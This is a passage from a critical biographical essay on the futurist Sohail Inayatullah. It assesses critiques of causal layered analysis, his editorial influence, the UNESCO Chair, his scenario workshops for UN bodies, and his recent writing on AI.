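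The most detailed outside criticism came from Chris Riedy, in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, which *Futures* published in 2008. Riedy uses Integral Theory, the American writer Ken Wilber's scheme for combining four kinds of knowledge: the behaviour of individuals, the workings of systems, individual psychology, and shared culture. Riedy found that CLA's litany and social causes both deal with behaviour and systems and differ mainly in the quality of the analysis, while worldview and myth both deal with culture. So the four layers are not four depths of one thing, and none covers individual psychology.

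Riedy also objected to the ranking of levels. Inayatullah says every level is necessary, but he writes in the 2004 introduction that CLA places a "higher" value on depth. Since the deep levels are the cultural ones, Riedy concluded that the method favours cultural explanations. A study of climate change needs emissions data, energy systems and people's private values as much as it needs the stories that make them resist action. This point does not depend on accepting Wilber's scheme, and the Bangkok case supports it. Riedy thought CLA valuable for drawing attention to culture, which other methods neglected, and proposed extending it.

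Inayatullah had partly answered this ten years earlier, in his 1998 article. He called the layers "indicative", admitted that they overlap, and said that arguing over what belongs where defeats their purpose. If a discussion does not fit the categories, he wrote, the group should make new ones. On psychology, the abstract of his 2017 chapter applies the method to "inner psychological worlds" as well as the material one, though applying the existing layers to the self is different from adding a layer for it.

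A harder problem is that two groups could find different myths beneath the same traffic jam, and CLA provides no way to tell which analysis is better. Inayatullah accepts this, writing that answers in CLA are "neither right nor wrong" and that what matters is the dialogue between levels. This is a reasonable defence of a workshop exercise meant to get people thinking, but a poor one of a research method, and he offers CLA as both. Some of the claims people make in these sessions are true or false. For example, enrolment and employment figures could have helped to settle whether a job boom was drawing students away from Southern Cross. The other possible test is whether CLA leads to wiser policies, as he hopes, but the 1998 cases do not cover what the organisations did after the workshops.

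### The Journal of Futures Studies

The *Journal of Futures Studies* began at Tamkang in November 1996. Kuo-Hua Chen, one of its editors, recalled in the Dubai Future Foundation's *Editing the Future* (2026) that he had started with an order from Clement Chang and no budget. The first issue had six articles, including an introduction by Chang, a paper by Slaughter and one by Inayatullah on the future of the United Nations.

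It is unclear when Inayatullah became an editor of the *Journal of Futures Studies*. The contributor's note from his QUT years mentions the board of *Periodica Islamica* but not this journal, so he may well have joined after 1998, around the time of the visiting chair. Sources also differ on his title. *About the trainers*, a biographical page, calls him editor-in-chief, while Leong writes that he handed over the role to José Ramos and then to Nur Anisah Abdullah, who is now managing editor. He evidently led the journal for some years, but "co-editor" describes his position better today. He still speaks for it in public, and he moderated the meeting, recorded by the Dubai Future Foundation, at which seven futures editors worried about "junk scholarship".

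The Journal of Futures Studies appeared twice a year at first and has been quarterly since August 2000. As of 2026, it is free to read and published by Tamkang University's new education department. It calls itself a mid-tier journal and reports an impact factor of 1.3, which is respectable for a small field and means that its recent articles are cited a little over once a year on average.

The journal is also one of the main outlets for CLA. In *Two Decades of Causal Layered Analysis*, Wahab (2024) gathered 292 papers from 2000 to 2022 that apply the method, and found that the *Journal of Futures Studies*, *Futures* and *Foresight* had published the most. Three of the eight most cited papers appeared in Inayatullah's journal, and he was the most published and most cited author. Interest has continued, and two of ten papers that his journal listed as in press in November 2026 name CLA in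 their titles.

Inayatullah invented CLA and edits the *Journal of Futures Studies*, so he has some influence over which studies of the method it publishes. Authors who use CLA know they will find a sympathetic editor, and those who think it worthless may send their work elsewhere. The journal invites papers that use CLA, among other methods. It also tells contributors to cite earlier work in the field, including the journal's own papers, which raises the citation counts of whatever is already popular. Inayatullah sits on the editorial boards of *Futures* and *Foresight* too. None of this shows that he has ever treated a paper unfairly, and *Futures* did publish Riedy's critique. But these influences make the number of CLA papers a weak sign of the method's quality.

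Wahab, who made the count, is the technical director of Metafuture, Inayatullah's own organisation. He left out papers that discuss CLA without applying it, which excludes most criticism. His total is a fair guide to how many researchers have used the method, but it doesn't measure the quality of their analyses.

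## Metafuture, the UNESCO Chair and recent work, to 2026

Inayatullah's main base outside the universities is Metafuture, the Brisbane educational think tank he founded with his wife, Ivana Milojević. Through it, the two publish essays, run workshops and teach online courses. One course, Become a Futurist, trains newcomers to the field, and another, Personal Futures, applies causal layered analysis to the student's own life. Metafuture's biography of him gives no founding year, but he and Milojević were working together by 1999, when they published an essay arguing that the internet would reproduce existing inequalities of gender, class, language and geography.

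Inayatullah brings political science, Sarkar's philosophy and four decades of dealing with officials, while Milojević brings feminist theory, research on education and a distrust of technology. In *Love, Power, and Spirit* (Milojević and Inayatullah, 2026), she recalls writing her undergraduate thesis on a typewriter in Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, and says that, unlike many of her colleagues, she found science fiction "laughable". She has since developed *The Heroine's Journey*, a series of stories about the future, including one about a girl who can see that the world is going to burn.

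### A workshop on cancer in Mongolia

In September 2022 the World Health Organization in Mongolia invited Inayatullah to teach an online workshop series on the future of health. According to *UNESCO Chair in Futures Studies* (2022), a report from the International Islamic University Malaysia, which hosts his chair, he was to use causal layered analysis to replace stories that were preventing change with ones that could win over the region's leaders. In an interview with the United Nations' staff college about a course he was helping to design for 2025, he described what seems to be the same project.

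The participants discussed several problems, from tobacco to gastric cancer. For cancer, they began with national health data, which according to Inayatullah showed a dramatic rise in cases. They then considered diet and other systemic causes. At the level of worldview, one participant proposed that the real cause was being caught between eras, because beliefs from the socialist period no longer suited a market economy. The group expressed this idea as a metaphor and then chose a new measure of success, the disappearance of gastric cancer from Mongolia. It also proposed changes for the Ministry of Health to make.

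Inayatullah told UNSSC that he had turned to foresight because traditional approaches were not working. He did not say what the metaphor was, what the group proposed or whether the ministry acted on it. His account also leaves out the main known cause of gastric cancer, infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which doctors can test for and treat whatever their patients believe about the market. Feeling caught between eras may well affect how people eat, drink and smoke. The workshop could still have been useful if it persuaded officials to care about prevention, which is closer to what the WHO had asked for.

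### Scenarios by degree of change

In Egypt, the UN Development Programme brought together its own senior staff, leading manufacturers and members of the cabinet to consider the country's direction and what it should do about AI. The group wrote four scenarios rather than listing problems and solutions, which Inayatullah told UNSSC would have been the usual approach.

In one, Egypt fails to narrow the gaps between rich and poor, between men and women, and between nations. In "One hundred million to a billion", manufacturers export beyond Egypt to the much larger African market. In "the Golden Key", new technology raises productivity and workers learn new skills. The last, "the Alibaba Transformation", connects street-level businesses and small firms to digital platforms, so the informal economy leads the change in manufacturing. Inayatullah called this an economic revolution from below. He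 did not tell UNSSC what the cabinet members did with it.

These scenarios seem to follow the change progression scenario method, which he developed with Milojević. It orders futures by degree of change, from none through marginal and adaptive to radical. He also guided the workshops for *Asia-Pacific Futures in 2040* (2021), a report by ESCAP, the UN's economic and social commission for the region. The report has four scenarios covering climate, air, ecosystems and cities.

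Unlike Dator's four futures, a scale of change has no obvious place for collapse, and it easily becomes a ranking from worse to better, which Dator had tried to avoid. In its brief for the 2040 project, ESCAP had already said that "business as usual" pointed to an undesirable future, so a scenario without change could only serve as a warning. The Egyptian set also ends with its most exciting story, which helps a group that needs encouragement but may hide the possibility that radical change would go badly.

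*Change Progression Scenario Method*, a literature review by Wahab and four co-authors, appeared in *World Futures Review* on 7 May 2026 and examines how people have applied the method. According to its abstract, the method challenges the assumption that the future will unfold in a predictable, linear way. Nearly every method in futures studies since the 1970s does the same, so this is little reason to choose it over the others. Wahab works for Metafuture, so an independent assessment would be more useful.

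### The UNESCO Chair

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, started its Chairs programme in 1992. By May 2024 the programme involved some 950 institutions in 120 countries, according to Wikipedia's *UNESCO Chairs*. UNESCO awards a chair to a university, which names a chairholder to lead it. The university normally applies through its country's National Commission for UNESCO and signs an agreement with UNESCO. It must also find most of the money, from its own budget or sponsors. A term usually lasts four years, as at HBKU, a university in Qatar whose newest chair runs from June 2025 to June 2029. UNESCO can renew the chair after reviewing the university's report on its work.

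Inayatullah's chair began at Universiti Sains Islam Malaysia (USIM), in Nilai, probably in June 2016. USIM's *Activity Report Y2016* (2017) gives the project's dates as June 2016 to June 2020, and IIUM's *UNESCO Chair Progress Report* also puts the inauguration in June 2016. The NEXT conference's biography of him dates the award to 2015, which may be when UNESCO approved the chair.

The chair later moved to IIUM, a larger university. IIUM calls it a continuation of the chair at USIM, but UNESCO treats it as a new one. UNESCO's list, updated on 19 May 2026, gives its year of establishment as 2021 and its full title as "UNESCO Chair on Futures Studies: Anticipation for Sustainability and Well Being" (UNESCO, 2026). The list names Inayatullah and Ahmad Faris Ismail, an engineer and deputy rector at IIUM, as the holders. It gives no end dates, but a four-year term from 2021 would have ended in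 2025, so UNESCO has probably renewed the chair.

The NEXT biography also calls it the first UNESCO Chair in futures studies. This may be true of chairs with that name. UNESCO's list dates a Brussels chair on images of the future to 2020, a Linz chair on anticipatory techniques to 2021, and a Tashkent chair with "Futures Studies" in its title to 2022. However, the list omits the former chair at USIM and may omit other closed chairs. The claim is wrong if it covers the whole field, because Roberto Poli held a UNESCO Chair in Anticipatory Systems at the University of Trento by 2014. Project Anticipation (2020) describes that chair's purpose as developing a "Discipline of Anticipation", which overlaps heavily with futures studies.

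Inayatullah had already held a UNESCO Chair in 1999, at the Centre for European Studies of the University of Trier in Germany, according to IIUM's *The Chairholder*. That chair was in a different subject, and the Malaysian chair did not grow out of it.

The chair belongs to IIUM's Sejahtera Centre for Sustainability and Humanity, named after a Malay word for well-being. The chair's programme is to train people in futures methods, publish case studies and support the Asia-Pacific Futures Network, which holds a yearly conference. Inayatullah describes the aim as moving from planting seeds of foresight to growing a forest. He also wants governments to look beyond gross domestic product and measure "prosperity, purpose, people, and planet", as well as partnerships.

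In practice, the chair seems to be largely a title under which he reports work he does in many places. USIM's report lists twenty-two workshops between July 2016 and November 2017, including four in Malaysia and eight in Australia. All four doctoral students in the report graduated from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland. Some of the Malaysian work concerned USIM itself, including a two-day workshop on whether the university would be "Relevant, Re-Designed or Redundant" by 2030.

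The reports are more useful as records of activity than as evaluations. IIUM's *UNESCO Chair in Future Studies Progress Report 2023-2024* (2025) opens with a foreword under the name of the new rector, Osman Bakar, that repeats the previous rector's 2022 foreword, including its celebration of the chair's "first year" at IIUM. Inayatullah is more careful about results. He writes that there is "no guarantee" that research, workshops and speeches make a difference, and asks only that a project have some chance of changing the rules by which institutions work.

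The previous rector, Dzulkifli Abdul Razak, held senior posts at several of the Malaysian universities that honoured Inayatullah. He led Universiti Sains Malaysia, in Penang, from 2000 to 2011, and it gave Inayatullah an honorary doctorate in March 2011. He chaired USIM's board from 2016 to 2018, and he was rector of IIUM during the chair's first year there. The reports don't show that he arranged any of this. Still, Inayatullah seems to have benefited from a sympathetic university leader in Malaysia, as he had in Taiwan under Clement Chang. The Malaysian chair has continued since Dzulkifli's time as rector ended.

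The Shaping Tomorrow Foresight Network gave him his other well-known award, the "Laurel" for all-time best futurist, in 2010. According to Metafuture, he is also among the top two per cent of the world's scientists by citation impact, which is unsurprising for the inventor of a popular method.

### Books since 2015

Two of the later books extend the 2004 reader on causal layered analysis. *CLA 2.0* (2015), which Inayatullah edited with Milojević, focuses on new applications in theory and method. *CLA 3.0* (2022) contains twenty-six chapters by forty-seven authors, on subjects from conflict to cities. Together they are good evidence that people in many fields find the method usable, but IIUM describes the 2022 volume as a celebration of thirty years of theory and practice, so it is unlikely to cover the method's failures.

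*What Works* (2015) collects case studies of foresight in practice. Its theme is probably close to that of a 2016 article on "what works in futures studies", in which he adapts the management saying "culture eats strategy for breakfast". In 2017 he gave the Hong Kong Police a talk on the same theme, whose title included "creating new narratives in policing". The idea is that a new plan will fail if the people carrying it out keep telling the old story about themselves.

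*Asia 2038* (2018), written with Lu Na, identifies ten disruptions that could change the continent and four futures that might follow. It imagines marriages between humans and AI systems, which Inayatullah and Lu Na treated as an early sign of a possible change, not a forecast. A Korean edition followed in 2021 with a new introduction and the date moved to 2040. The change matters little in a book of scenarios, though it suggests that the original year was never very important.

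In 2020 he worked on *Futures Thinking in Asia and the Pacific*, an Asian Development Bank handbook for officials. It draws lessons from the bank's trials of foresight in seven countries, from Armenia to Timor-Leste, and introduces emerging issues analysis, scenario planning and backcasting. The handbook argues that a development bank should consider several possible futures for the region before it lends.

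*The End of the Cow* (2022), with Milojević, returns to the emerging issues Inayatullah had learned to look for in Hawaii. It covers five, including the decline of cattle farming, women's leadership and the changing family. Sarkar also remains an influence. *Prout in Power*, which Inayatullah published with a Delhi press in 2017, discusses policies based on Sarkar's economic theory.

*Aeon and Mewtronix: A Futures Tale* (2024) is a story, and Metafuture lists translations into nine languages. Inayatullah told UNSSC that leaders would fall asleep when he presented his research in the 1980s, and that he realised he was filling the room with data without telling a story. That experience may help to explain why he turned to fiction.

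### Statements on AI since 2023

Inayatullah wrote about AI early, but the record of what he has said about it in these years is thin, consisting mainly of a short summary of one talk, part of an interview and one long article. IIUM lists several workshops for Victoria Police in 2023 and 2024, and one on trust in global policing in Dubai in March 2024, but reports no statements about AI from them. Metafuture lists the World Library and Information Congress in Busan among his recent and forthcoming engagements, but provides no text.

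On 3 August 2023 he spoke in Brisbane to Australia's national curriculum authority about AI and the future of teaching. According to IIUM's very general summary, he discussed how AI could change teaching and learning, and urged educators to adapt to it.

He was a little more specific in the UNSSC interview, where he asked what the United Nations would look like in 2070 if AI did ninety per cent of its present work, and whether anyone could ensure that the algorithms were inclusive. He left both questions for the course's participants to answer. He also said that most people had not understood his work on AI in the 1980s, and that ChatGPT had suddenly made the subject make sense to everyone.

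*Love, Power, and Spirit*, an invited article published in the *Journal of Awareness-Based Systems Change* in 2026, is by far the fullest statement. In his own part, Inayatullah recalls the Hawaii courts, where he and his colleagues thought AI would probably take over repetitive cases and free judges for harder ones. He still sees a potential for sentience and legal personhood in AI, but he now asks what would happen if it gained rights, "even if nominal rights as with animals". He is more tentative here than in 1998, when he insisted that robots would have rights one day.

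Most of the article is joint work. Its four scenarios follow the change progression pattern. In the "Wild West Web", corporations do as they like, jobs as people know them disappear, and insecure work spreads through gig platforms. The authors call this "essentially the no-change future", which makes sense only if they mean the same people stay in charge. In "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", national governments regulate as little as they can for fear of missing the AI revolution, while retraining and an uneven basic income reduce the harm.

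In the adaptive future, AI tutors are everywhere and teachers become coaches who encourage critical thinking and look after students' emotional and spiritual well-being. Cooperatively run AI platforms distribute wealth more widely. The radical future, which the authors prefer, is a joint evolution of humans, AI and spirit. Basic income was one of Inayatullah's main demands in 1998, but he now places it in the scenario of marginal change. He seems to have concluded that compensating people for lost work would not change who owns the technology.

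The main risk Milojević and Inayatullah name is "algorithmic violence", the harm that software does by limiting who can appear in a system and how. Their example is a drop-down menu that may force a person born in Yugoslavia to pick a country that did not exist when they were born. They suggest adding an "other" option and a space to explain.

They then claim that the link between such omissions and people's deaths is "measurable", but they measure nothing. They describe Hamid Khazaei, an Iranian asylum seeker who died after delays in treating a leg infection in Australia's offshore detention system, and Wishma Sandamali, a Sri Lankan woman who died in detention in Japan. Some automated systems may well cause deaths, but by the article's own account, people and institutions failed to provide care in both these cases, and it identifies no algorithm that made the decision in either.

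In an example from war, they write that programmers in Gaza have set how many other deaths are allowed for each Hamas operative killed, and they call for "global, implementable rules on the use of weaponized AI". They also want global regulation of online learning to protect quality and equity. They do not say which body would write these rules or how it would enforce them against a government that refused. The article focuses more on the awareness and values of AI designers than on laws.

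At a workshop in Thailand, participants imagined a holographic Buddha that would offer moral guidance. A year later, Inayatullah and the coder Karla Congson used AI to create "digital twins" of the Buddha and of Sarkar. Users can ask the twins for personal or policy advice, and the programs base their answers on the two men's texts. The article warns that AI amplifies its designers' biases, and this must also apply to a Sarkar twin that one of Sarkar's admirers helped to make. Sarkar died in 1990, so he cannot correct the twin's advice on questions he never considered.
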